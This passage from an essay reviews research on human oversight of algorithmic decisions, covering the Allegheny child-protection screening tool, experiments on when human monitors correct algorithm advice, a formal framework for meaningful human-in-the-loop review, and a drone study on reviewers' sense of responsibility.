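| Accuracy of the tool alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Accuracy of workers with the tool | 46.5% | 50.4% |

The main finding held, since workers still made the gap much smaller than the tool would have. But the improvement over the years before the tool shrank from more than two points to less than one, and the accuracy result reversed. An agency that had published only the first analysis could have used it to argue for automation.

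Even the corrected accuracy figures are weak evidence. The researchers counted an investigation as correct if the child was removed from home within two years or reported again within two months. Those outcomes depend partly on the decision, because a family that nobody investigates is less likely to lose a child to foster care. The workers were also not trying to predict these outcomes. A smaller racial gap is not necessarily an improvement, since it could mean that fewer children who needed help received it.

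A tool can also reduce disparities in people's decisions. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that giving workers access to a risk score reduced racial disproportion in investigations of low-risk children. One suggested reason is that workers may rely more on stereotypes when they have no score. An agency testing whether its workers correct a tool's errors should therefore also test whether the tool improves their decisions.

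### Monitors who left the worst advice alone

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) found almost the opposite of the Allegheny result. In their online experiment, 292 participants did a prediction task and chose whether to take a recommendation from an algorithm or from another participant. Some had to accept the recommendation, while others could adjust it. Participants chose the algorithm over an equally accurate human 66% of the time, and more often if they could adjust its recommendation. But those who could make adjustments were less likely to intervene when the recommendation was among the least accurate, and human involvement made the resulting decisions less accurate.

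For a yes-or-no decision, the equivalent would be a d lower than f. Review would then increase the number of errors for any model that is right more than half the time. The chance to make corrections also made people more willing to use the algorithm, which is a concern because they then made those corrections in the wrong places.

The two results are compatible. In a summary of their study, Sele and Chugunova say that the effect of human involvement probably depends on how reliable the algorithm is, how much expertise the monitor has, and whether the monitor can see and understand the information behind the recommendation. Allegheny's workers had professional experience, the caller's account and the original records. Green plans to begin with experiments on laypeople, which are quick and cheap, but an agency that relied on them alone might reject a procedure that works with trained staff.

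### Whether the reviewer has a real choice

A reviewer may be good at finding errors and still have no effect on the outcome. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, describe three kinds of arrangement. In trivial monitoring, a person can only let the machine continue or stop it. In endpoint action, the person makes one real choice at the end, such as picking among routes a navigation system has planned. They count a choice as real only if different answers can lead to different results. In involved interaction, the person and the machine exchange information repeatedly.

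They warn that it is hard to prove a procedure is more than a façade, since an organisation could ask a reviewer many questions and ignore the answers. One practical test is to enter different answers in a copy of the system and follow each case to the end. If a reviewer at a company like Uber clears a driver, the account should reopen and stay open unless new evidence appears. The reviewer has no real choice if a manager routinely reverses the override, or if the software cancels it the next day with an identical flag.

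Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction, but they argue for it from the theory of computation, not from trials. They also argue that this interaction makes responsibility harder to assign, because the person and the machine have both shaped the result at several points.

Support for reviewers can also weaken their sense of responsibility. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen listed six actions and an AI system blocked any it classified as unsafe, leaving some participants with all six choices and others with four, two or one. In the first nine emergencies, the system never blocked the right action. In the tenth, the drone crashed whatever the participant did.

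Participants with only one available action made more accurate decisions than everyone else, but felt less responsible for the crash. Those with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six, and were no more accurate. All participants could also reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone.

The experiment measured how responsible people felt, not how responsible they were, and the participants were not trained operators. Faas and colleagues worry that designers might offer a second, useless option so that overseers still feel responsible. Asking reviewers whether they feel responsible therefore can't show that they have real control. The institution has to check that reviewers could have known the output was wrong and had an option that would have prevented the harm.
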